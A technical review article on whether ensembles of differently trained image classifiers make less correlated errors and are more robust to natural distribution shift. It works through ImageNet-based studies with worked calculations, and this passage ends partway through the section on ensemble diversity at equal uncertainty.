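# Ensembles of differently trained image models and the diversity of their errors

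## What an ensemble is and how robustness to natural shift is measured

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models, called its members, into one prediction. In image classification, the members are usually neural networks that could each label a photograph alone. Combining them helps only where they do not all make the same mistake. If every member labels a husky as a wolf, the ensemble will too. Networks trained in the same way share many of their mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much it helps to mix networks with different designs, training objectives or training images. The disagreement matters most for photographs unlike the training images, because accuracy on them often drops sharply.

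An image classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class it can assign. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Models are usually tested on its validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes (*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, 2024). Accuracy on these images is called in-distribution accuracy because they were gathered in the same way as the training set. Researchers use CIFAR-10 for experiments that need less computation. It has ten classes of 6,000 images each, all 32 by 32 pixels.

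### Combining the members

The simplest way to combine the members' predictions is to average them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, average the members' probabilities for each class and note that this is far more common than averaging the logits. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, average logits. The choice can change the result. If there are two classes and two members give the true one probabilities of 0.999 and 0.2, averaging the probabilities yields 0.60, while averaging the logits and converting back yields 0.94. Logit averaging gives an extremely confident member more weight because a logit grows without limit as the probability nears one.

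The members of a homogeneous ensemble share the same architecture, data and training recipe. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. Researchers usually call this a deep ensemble. The members of a heterogeneous ensemble differ in architecture, training objective or training data.

### The shifted test sets

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set consists of unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Seven natural test sets recur in the evidence on ensembles:

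- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because ResNet-50, a widely used network, got them wrong.
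- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ImageNet-Sketch: sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in classes and scale, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
- ObjectNet: 50,000 photographs of household objects against random backgrounds and at random angles, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
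- CIFAR-10.1: about 2,000 new images for the CIFAR-10 classes, on which common networks fell from 93% to about 85%, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).
- CINIC-10: the CIFAR-10 images plus 210,000 shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes, from Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the main synthetic set. It contains the ImageNet validation images altered by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions. *RobustART* (2021) counts 15 types of corruption, each at five severities.

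Models can score low on one of these sets even when its images are not unusual. Recht and colleagues measured drops of 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, although its images came from the same website and period as the originals. They attribute the drops to the new images being slightly harder. The ImageNet-R paper by Hendrycks and colleagues cites a later estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built.

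Robustness to synthetic corruptions is an uncertain guide to robustness to natural shifts. Among the models they tested that had robustness training or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to image corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, after allowing for in-distribution accuracy. The ImageNet-R paper reports evidence against the general conclusion that synthetic robustness doesn't carry over to natural shifts. Training on artificially distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, but it hardly helped with storefronts photographed in a different country. Robustness on ImageNet-C thus seems to carry over better to changes of texture and style than to other natural shifts.

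### Where two members disagree

Any two classifiers divide a test set into images that both get right, that exactly one gets right, and that neither gets right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call the share that exactly one gets right the error inconsistency. Adding it to the share that both get right gives the oracle accuracy, which is the accuracy an ensemble would have if it always picked the correct classifier when there was one. The conversion rate is the share of the images that exactly one classifier gets right that the ensemble also gets right.

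Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a homogeneous pair of ResNet-50s, which differed only in their starting weights, and found an error inconsistency of 8.5% on ImageNet. If both networks have an accuracy of 76.2%, each is the only one that is right on 4.25% of the images. Both are right on 71.95% and neither is right on 19.55%, so the oracle accuracy is 80.45%. The ensemble's accuracy was 77.31%.

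Averaging cannot lose an image that both members get right, since the true class leads in both sets of scores and so leads in their mean. It can even rescue an image that both get wrong. Let one member give wolf 0.5, husky 0.4 and fox 0.1, and the other fox 0.5, husky 0.4 and wolf 0.1. The average puts husky first, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others. Oracle accuracy is therefore a ceiling only for rules that pick one member's answer. Such rescues are rare, though: Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted 94 for a pair of this kind, about 0.2% of the validation set. Take those away, and the two ResNet-50s had a conversion rate of roughly 60%. (The paper also gives 76.5% as the accuracy of its base network, which would change the result by only a point or two.)

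Apart from the rare rescues, the accuracy of a two-member ensemble follows a simple rule:

ensemble accuracy = share both get right + conversion rate × error inconsistency

The members' average accuracy is the share of images both get right plus half the error inconsistency. An ensemble of two therefore beats its average member only if it gets more than half of the inconsistent images right. Beating the better member is harder when the two differ in accuracy. If the better one is right on 70% of the inconsistent images, the ensemble must be right on more than 70% of them. High error inconsistency leaves room for a gain but does not guarantee one, and a weak member can raise inconsistency just by making many extra mistakes.

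### Why averaging beats the average member

Accuracy counts only the top answer. A loss function also takes account of the probabilities, and for one such function the benefit of averaging has an exact formula. The Brier score of a prediction is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Lower is better. On every single image,

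ensemble loss = average member loss − variance of the members' predictions

where the variance is the sum of the variances for each class. The reason is the ordinary rule that the mean squared distance of a set of numbers from a target equals the squared distance of their mean from the target, plus their variance.

Take two classes and two members that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3.

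| | Probability of the true class | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| Second member | 0.3 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 |
| Average of the two losses | | 0.50 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |

Each member lies 0.3 from the mean prediction on both classes, so the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which equals the difference between 0.50 and 0.32. Equation 6 in Abe and colleagues gives this identity with the sign reversed, which would make averaging harmful, but the derivation in their Appendix D ends with the correct sign.

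An ensemble's predictive diversity, also called the Jensen gap, is the average loss of its members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. For the Brier score, the gap equals the variance of its members' predictions. For the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, the gap is also never negative but has a different value, about 0.14 in the example.

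This identity compares an ensemble with its average member and does not show whether the ensemble beats its best one. In the example, the first member alone had a loss of 0.02, a sixteenth of the ensemble's. The identity also does not show whether a single larger network with the same accuracy, parameter count or amount of computation would do as well as the ensemble. The variance depends only on the predictions, so it can be computed without knowing the right answers. Adding a member that guesses wildly may increase the variance but raise the average loss by more, which would make the ensemble worse.

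### Confidence and temperature

When two members disagree, the more confident one usually determines the ensemble's answer. This works well if confidence tracks correctness, but an overconfident member can override a more accurate one. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by a single number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The temperature is chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled images. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so a single model's answers and accuracy do not change.

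Correcting a member's overconfidence with a temperature can change an ensemble's answer even when no member's answer changes. Suppose there are two classes, and one member gives the true class a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.2. Their average is 0.45, so the ensemble is wrong. If the second member is overconfident and needs a temperature of 2, its 0.2 becomes 0.33. The average rises to 0.52, and the ensemble is right.

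Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate every model this way to get the most from their ensembles. Among members of similar accuracy, the temperatures ranged from 0.3 for ALIGN, an image-text model, to 1.7 for one network trained on ImageNet labels. An uncalibrated heterogeneous ensemble may therefore do badly because its members' confidences are on different scales, even if their errors complement each other. But calibration on familiar images may not last under shift. Abe and colleagues found that single models' expected calibration error, a standard measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had little correlation between in-distribution and shifted images.

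### The accuracy line and effective robustness

An ensemble may score higher than its members on shifted photographs simply because it is a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% under shift, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images even though it loses 14 points and the first loses five.

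To separate the two effects one needs to know what accuracy under shift to expect from a given in-distribution accuracy. Single models turn out to follow a tight trend, the accuracy line, for reasons connected with how similar their predictions are. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted

accuracy on the new images = 1.11 × accuracy on the original images − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should reach about 64.2% on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% should reach about 68.6%. An ensemble that raises ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 80% should gain about 4.4 points on ImageNetV2 even if it has no special robustness.

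Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting this expectation. With β for the accuracy line, Taori and colleagues define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

A positive value means the model is above the line. The same formula applies to an ensemble, treated as one model. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) notes that values above one percentage point are extremely rare among ImageNet models.

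A straight line through raw percentages does not hold over the whole range. One of the weaker ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested, a method older than deep networks, scored 35.1% on the original images. The formula predicts 18.8% for it on ImageNetV2, and it got 24.1%. Later studies therefore rescale both axes before fitting, using

logit(a) = log(a / (1 − a))

where a is an accuracy between 0 and 1. This stretches the scale near the ends, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 60%. After fitting the line in the rescaled space, one converts its predictions back to ordinary accuracy and takes the difference there. Taori and colleagues fit the line only to standard models, trained on nothing but ImageNet and without techniques meant to add robustness. For sets that cover only some ImageNet classes, they measure in-distribution accuracy on those same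 classes.

A model with high effective robustness can still be inaccurate. Networks trained to resist tiny crafted perturbations averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test of small changes between video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Conversely, an ensemble may classify more shifted images correctly than any of its members and still be exactly on the line. Such an ensemble would be the better choice for labeling those images, but it would count as a negative result on whether diversity brings a distinct kind of robustness.

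The measure is harder to apply to ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. As a result, models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models. Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, so an ensemble's distance from the line depends heavily on which side of that point the ensemble falls.

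## The case that differently trained models make usefully different errors

On one view, how a network learns affects which images it gets wrong, so two equally accurate networks that learned in very different ways should be able to correct many of each other's mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in 2021, when most of the evidence was against it. Accurate networks rarely missed an image that a less accurate one got right, and ensembles of networks that had each seen only part of the training set did no better than a single network trained on all of it. But most accurate networks of that period had learned in similar ways, from ImageNet's labels or comparable ones. Image-text models such as CLIP and ALIGN, which learn instead to match photographs with their accompanying text, had just become accurate enough for a fair comparison.

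### Earlier ensembles with varied settings or architectures

Two groups had already combined differently trained networks within ordinary supervised training. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) varied the hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the penalty on large weights. They trained 100 networks with random settings and built an ensemble by greedy selection, repeatedly adding whichever network most improved the ensemble's score on held-out validation images. They then trained new networks with the chosen settings from several random seeds and selected again.

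On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an ensemble of four ResNet-20s chosen in this way reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for four that differed only in seed and 68.2% for a single network. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over networks that differed only in seed was only 0.3 points.

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, varied the architecture instead. They trained pools of 200 to 400 networks with different architectures and greedily selected up to ten for an ensemble. They also compared three-member mixed ensembles with a homogeneous ensemble built from the best of 15,625 architectures. The mixed ensemble had lower error on CIFAR-100 (23.3% against 26.4%) but higher error on CIFAR-10 (7.6% against 7.2%). Several of the mixed ensembles outperformed homogeneous ones even though their average member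 was weaker.

Neither study tested natural shifts. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ten-member ensembles of Zaidi and colleagues had an error of 37.4%, against 41.1% for the best homogeneous ensemble. However, they selected the members using images with other kinds of corruption, which may not be available when the shift is unknown. Wenzel and colleagues selected members without such images and found that mean accuracy on corrupted images was similar for all their ensembles, mixed or not.

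### The comparison of 82 models

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained or collected 82 models and paired them with a fixed base model, a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet's labels. They sorted the pairs by how the second model's training differed from the base model's:

- Seed: the same network with new starting weights.
- Hyperparameters (51 models): ResNets with other settings, such as a different learning rate.
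- Architecture (17 models): other designs that also learned from ImageNet's labels, including EfficientNet and ViT, a vision transformer.
- Framework (2 models): a different training objective on the same images. One of the two, SimCLR, learns without labels by giving two altered copies of a photograph similar internal representations.
- Dataset (12 models): models that had learned from large collections outside the standard ImageNet training set, including CLIP and ALIGN.

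The categories are cumulative, since a model trained on a different dataset usually also has a different architecture, different hyperparameters and often a different objective. They therefore order models from similar to dissimilar training but do not isolate the effect of each difference.

The main analysis includes only models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, which leaves 50 partners for the base model. Each ensemble averages the logits of the base model and one partner, after each model has been calibrated with its own temperature. Because the models are so close in accuracy, a large gain cannot come simply from the partner being better.

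The table shows seven of the pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures with the earlier formulas for two-member ensembles. The conversion rates are two to four points too high because they also count the few images that the ensemble gets right even though both members get them wrong.

| Second member | Difference | Its accuracy | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy | Oracle accuracy (calculated) | Conversion rate (calculated) |
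|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.31% | 80.5% | 63% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.65% | 82.2% | 69% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.85% | 82.7% | 74% |
| SimCLR | Framework | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.35% | 82.3% | 69% |
| CLIP-S, fitted classifier | Dataset | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.42% | 84.4% | 77% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Dataset | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.22% | 87.1% | 82% |
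| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.42% | 87.3% | 83% |

A zero-shot classifier picks a class by matching the image to the class names and uses no ImageNet labels. For CLIP-S, the smaller CLIP model, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues instead added a linear classifier on top of the network and trained that classifier on ImageNet's labels.

Error inconsistency and ensemble accuracy both tend to rise with the difference in training. Changing hyperparameters hardly helped. Inconsistency never exceeded 11.3%, and the best such pair reached an ensemble accuracy of 77.5%. The large increase came with the image-text models. The categories of training difference overlap, though. ViT-B/16 disagreed with ResNet-50 more often than either framework model did. A small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset, counts as a dataset difference but had an inconsistency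 of only 12.5%, about the same as several ordinary architectures.

### The ResNet-50 and ALIGN pair

The ALIGN pair shows how much combining two models could improve accuracy. The models have an average accuracy of 75.85%, and exactly one of them is right on 23.0% of the images, which is their error inconsistency. Subtracting half of that, 11.5 points, from the average accuracy gives the share of images that both get right, 64.4%. At least one model is right on 87.3%, which is the oracle accuracy. The last column below shows what would happen if the two models' errors were statistically independent. All three columns are calculated from the published accuracies and inconsistencies.

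| | ResNet-50 with a new seed | ResNet-50 with ALIGN | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72.0% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Exactly one right | 8.5% | 23.0% | 36.6% |
| Neither right | 19.6% | 12.7% | 5.8% |

With independent errors, the inconsistency would be

0.762 × 0.245 + 0.755 × 0.238 = 0.366

where each product is one model's accuracy times the other's error rate. The ALIGN pair gets less than two thirds of the way there, and both models fail together more than twice as often as they would by chance. Expressed as a correlation coefficient, where 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same images and 0 means no relation, the figure is about 0.77 for the new seed and 0.37 for ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe the errors as increasingly uncorrelated. It would be more exact to call them less correlated.

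The ALIGN pair's ensemble also resolves disagreements better than the reseeded pair's. An ensemble can classify an image correctly even when both members get it wrong, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted 355 such images, about 0.7% of the validation set, for a pair from the dataset category. If the ALIGN pair had a similar number, its conversion rate was about 80%, compared with about 60% for the reseeded pair. An ensemble's gain over its average member equals the inconsistency times the amount by which the conversion rate exceeds one half. At the reseeded pair's conversion rate, the ALIGN pair would have gained 3.0 points over its average member instead of 7.6.

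### Confidence and specialisation

A high conversion rate requires the correct member to be the more confident one. To check this, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues plotted each image as a point, with one member's confidence on each axis, and measured the point's angle to see which member was more confident. They preferred the angle to the difference in confidence because it more closely matches the threshold at which the ensemble switches from one member's answer to the other's.

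With two ResNet-50s, neither network was noticeably more confident than the other on the images that it alone classified correctly. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 differed somewhat in confidence on such images, and ResNet-50 and CLIP-S differed much more. When only one of ResNet-50 and CLIP-S classified an image correctly, that model was usually the more confident of the two.

Part of this specialisation depends on what the photograph shows. CLIP-S was better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the cause is CLIP's training collection, which its makers assembled quite differently from ImageNet. EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet-50 also specialised, but not in any recognisable group of classes.

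Weighting the two models by subject barely helped. Giving ResNet-50 more weight on natural classes and CLIP-S more on man-made ones raised accuracy from 80.42% to 80.45%, a difference of fewer than 15 images. Equal weights were already close to the best, apparently because calibration had put the models' confidences on the same scale. The ensemble therefore benefits mostly from the models' confidence on individual images, so the result depends on calibration.

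### Weaker members

If training matters this much, even a clearly worse model might help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired ResNet-50 with a zero-shot CLIP-S that was only 63.3% accurate, and the ensemble reached 78.0% accuracy (77.7% in another part of the paper). By calculation, only ResNet-50 was right on 19.9% of the images, and only CLIP-S was right on 6.9%. To beat ResNet-50, the ensemble had to be right on more than 74% of these inconsistent images, and it was right on about 81%.

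The researchers then started from BiT-1k, which was 82.9% accurate. It had been trained on JFT, a very large labelled collection at Google, and then on ImageNet. They repeatedly added whichever model helped most, choosing from models that were at most 77.4% accurate, and reached 86.7%. For each strong model, the most helpful first addition had usually been trained with a different objective, different data or both. Adding zero-shot ALIGN to EfficientNet-B3 raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9%, and adding a network trained only on ImageNet's labels to the fitted version of CLIP-L raised it from 85.0% to 85.7%.

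Greedy selection can overstate accuracy if it uses the test images, because some candidates will score well by luck. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues chose the members that maximised accuracy and mention no separate images for this step, whereas Wenzel and colleagues and Zaidi and colleagues selected on validation data. The effect is probably small here, since the standard error of an accuracy near 87% on 50,000 images is about 0.15 points and the gain was 3.8 points, but a test on new images would be needed to confirm this. One step that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report also looks wrong. They give 83.2% as the accuracy with the best first partner for BiT-1k, yet elsewhere in the paper pairing it with ResNet-50, which is also weaker than BiT-1k, gives 84.3%.

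### Combining features

Ensembles combine networks' answers, but researchers can also combine the networks' features, the numbers that each network computes from an image just before the final classification. If an accurate network's features contained all the information in another network's features, combining the two sets would add nothing.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a random mix of features from ResNet-50 and a second network. They used no more features in total than ResNet-50 has, so that extra size could not explain an improvement. A half-and-half mix beat the full feature set of either network, and the gain was largest when the second network was CLIP-S. They then ranked the combined features by a measure of diversity and counted how many the classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. On average, it needed 2,304 features when the networks differed in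 seed, 2,057 when they differed in hyperparameters, 1,392 when they differed in architecture and 512 when they differed in dataset.

They also tried Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 classes of objects, using the features of CLIP-S and two of the most accurate ImageNet models of the time, ViT-G/14 and MPL. The best pair scored 91.4, against 90.7 for the best single model, and the best pairs did not include MPL, the most accurate of the three on ImageNet. This comparison is weaker than the one on ImageNet because each pair had more features than either of its members.

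In more recent work, adding differently trained networks did not always help. Liu and Jiang (2026), in *When More Foundation Models Means Less*, combined the features of six such networks, adding them one at a time in a fixed order. With ten labelled images per class, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 60.3% with CLIP alone, 80.1% after adding DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and 80.4% after adding a third network. The remaining three brought no further gain. The first jump may show only that DINOv2 suits CIFAR-100 better than CLIP does. On traffic signs, adding DINOv2 to CLIP reduced accuracy from 61.2% to 51.5%, but with the full training set, accuracy was highest with five networks. Adding different features can therefore reduce accuracy when there are too few labelled images to learn which features matter.

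### Much stronger partners

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also paired ResNet-50 with seven models outside the accuracy window, and adding it made the three most accurate of them worse. The middle columns are again calculations. The "conversion rate needed" is the share of the inconsistent images on which the stronger member is right.

| Stronger member | Its accuracy | Only ResNet-50 right | Conversion rate needed | Conversion rate reached | Ensemble accuracy |
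|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.89% | 3.4% | 70% | 71% | 80.98% |
| BiT-1k | 82.85% | 4.6% | 71% | 80% | 84.28% |
| ALIGN, fitted classifier | 84.71% | 4.2% | 75% | 80% | 85.50% |
| CLIP-L, fitted classifier | 85.04% | 3.8% | 77% | 79% | 85.36% |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.31% | 2.2% | 87% | 82% | 87.48% |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.93% | 2.6% | 85% | 82% | 88.40% |
| MPL | 90.24% | 1.7% | 90% | 83% | 88.97% |

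MPL and ResNet-50 have an error inconsistency of 17.4%, higher than that of the pair with CLIP-S, but nearly all of it comes from images that only MPL gets right. The conversion rate stays around 80% in all but the first row, while the rate needed to match the better member rises above that. A weighted average could avoid the loss of accuracy by giving ResNet-50 almost no weight. But even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers could add only 1.7 points to MPL's accuracy, so the benefit of different training depends heavily on the members being similar in accuracy.

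The same figures raise a doubt about the best pairs in the main comparison, because ResNet-50 may have helped partly by supplying information that ImageNet's labels would also have supplied about the boundaries between classes. ALIGN and CLIP-L fall inside the accuracy window only as zero-shot classifiers. With a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels, they reach 84.7% and 85.0%, which is more than their zero-shot versions achieve when each is paired with ResNet-50. Adding ResNet-50 to ALIGN gains 7.2 points when ALIGN is zero-shot, but 0.8 points when it has a fitted classifier.

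CLIP-S with a fitted classifier is the cleaner case, because it uses ImageNet's labels and is still about as accurate as ResNet-50. An ensemble of the two beat the better member by 4.2 points. Pairing ResNet-50 with a copy trained from a new seed gained 1.1 points, and pairing it with ViT-B/16, the best of the 17 architectures, gained 2.7. Different training still has a clear advantage here, but 4 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 7.

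### Later tests with other models

Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, repeated the error count on a larger scale, with 466 random pairs from 301 ImageNet models. On about 2% of all images, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, even when their accuracies differed by up to 20 percentage points. These images tended to cluster in related classes. The figure for a ResNet-50 with random weights was 0.03%, so the 2% reflects real knowledge. But 2% is small compared with what independent errors would produce. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 80% erred independently, only the weaker would be right on 12% of all images.

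Averaging the predictions of such a pair would be unlikely to beat the stronger model. Only the stronger model would be correct on 22% of the images and only the weaker on 2%, so the ensemble would have to get more than 92% of these disagreements right. Roth and colleagues trained one model further on the other's predictions, using only the images where the other gave the true class a higher probability. This improved the model in 92.5% of the pairs, compared with 32.5% for the standard method of learning from another network. Further training can therefore transfer at least some of a differently trained model's strengths to a single network.

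*Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2025) reports ensemble accuracies for eleven pairs of mostly newer ImageNet models. Every ensemble beat its better member, but only by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. For example, DINOv2 (81.3%) and MAE (83.4%), a network that first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, reached 84.3% together. Pairs whose training differed more did not clearly gain more. Four pairs that included DINOv2 gained 0.9 to 1.4 points, and three pairs of vision transformers that differed mainly in size gained 0.8 to 1.3.

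Jain and colleagues nevertheless see support for the 2021 finding, because DINOv2 improved most when it and a differently trained network learned from each other. Their method also trained DINOv2 on ImageNet's labels, which may account for part of that improvement. None of their pairs included an image-text model, so they did not repeat the comparison that produced the largest gains in 2021.

Other tests suggest that different training is neither necessary nor sufficient for models to make usefully different errors. In *Synergy and Diversity in CLIP*, Rodriguez-Opazo, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP models that share their data and objective and differ only in architecture, and found notable differences in how they represent and classify images. They combined the models, using as little as one labelled image per class to tune the combination, and gained up to 39.1% over the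 best single model, though that was the best case among many datasets.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so models from different developers still often failed together. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. On the main benchmark, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, against 86.3% for the best model and 95.1% for an oracle. The task is harder to compare with classification because the answers are open-ended and the models ranged in accuracy from 60% to 86%. Still, like the pairs with MPL and ViT-G/14, the result shows that a simple rule can fall well short of a high oracle accuracy.

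Less overlap in errors does not always mean a larger gain. *LE-GDA* (2026) describes ensembles of classifiers built on different features from a CLIP network and fitted with only a few labelled images. In these ensembles, less overlap was not reliably related to larger gains (rank correlation 0.22, p = 0.17). The classifiers share one network, so the test covers a much narrower range of differences than the 2021 comparison, which found a strong link between inconsistency and gain.

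### Ordinary test images

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report ensemble accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet test images, which is the most important gap in the evidence on robustness. They used a different collection, Pascal VOC, but fitted a new classifier to its labels, so that test does not show how a finished ensemble performs on unfamiliar photographs. Jain and colleagues also tested their pairs only on the ImageNet validation set.

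An increase from 76.2% to 83.4% on ImageNet corresponds to an increase from about 64% to 72% on the new photographs, according to the accuracy line for ImageNetV2. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN ensemble would have to exceed 72% on those photographs to show any effective robustness, and beat ALIGN alone on them to show that ResNet-50 had contributed. Even then, a single larger network might do equally well, an objection that Abe and colleagues raised in 2022 against both homogeneous and heterogeneous ensembles.

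## The case that an ensemble is no more robust than one larger model

Several early papers credited the robustness of ensembles to disagreement among their members. In 2022, Abe and colleagues tested this against the simpler explanation that ensembles are robust just because they are better classifiers. They compared ensembles with single networks that performed about equally well on ordinary images, and found that the ensembles had almost no advantage in robustness. Some of the ensembles combined different kinds of networks, so the results also bear on whether such mixing adds robustness.

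### The early claims for deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed homogeneous ensembles as a simple way to make neural networks less overconfident. On ImageNet, one of their networks had an error of 22.2%, five together had 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. They also trained networks only on ImageNet's photographs of dogs and then showed them photographs of other things. The more members an ensemble had, the more uncertain it was about these unfamiliar images. A natural explanation is that the members agree on images similar to the training images, which they have all fitted, but nothing forces them to agree on other images.

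*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles with several other ways of estimating uncertainty, using 80 combinations of image corruption and severity. Ensembles were the most accurate under distribution shift. On corrupted ImageNet images, their median expected calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.102 for a single ResNet-50, or 0.072 after temperature scaling.

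Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, concluded that ensembles had done best in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues because networks trained from different starting weights make diverse predictions. Such networks disagreed much more than snapshots from a single training run or slightly altered copies of one trained network. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, the divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent networks and 0.153 for snapshots of one run. The gap between independent networks and the alternatives also widened as images became more corrupted.

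These comparisons mostly held the network's size fixed. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone could explain the ensembles' advantage by doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network. Under medium to heavy corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original. This is early evidence against the view that Abe and colleagues later defended. But the wider network may not have matched a ten-member ensemble on ordinary images, and Abe and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a single network does.

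### Diversity at equal uncertainty

Abe and colleagues confirmed that an ensemble's members disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. They doubted that this disagreement was separate evidence of shift, because each member is also less certain on shifted images.

To separate the two effects, they measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. This is 0 when all the probability is on one class and rises as the probability spreads out. With this measure, every image satisfies

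ensemble uncertainty = variance of the members' predictions + average member uncertainty

where the variance is the same quantity as in the formula for the Brier score. Take the earlier example of two members that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The variance is 0.18, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, the sum of the two.

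The test then has four steps:

1. For every ordinary and every shifted image, compute the average member uncertainty and the variance.
2. For each set of images, fit a smooth curve that gives the expected variance at every level of average member uncertainty.
3. Compare the two curves, expressing the difference between them as a percentage of the area under the curve for ordinary images.
4. Shuffle the images between the two sets 100 times and repeat the calculation, to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

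An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose the variance averages 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones. If 10% of the ordinary images and 30% of the shifted images are hard, the average variance is 0.019 on the ordinary set and 0.037 on the shifted one. Diversity nearly doubles only because the shifted set has a larger share of hard images. On average, the members disagree as much about a hard ordinary image as about a hard shifted one.

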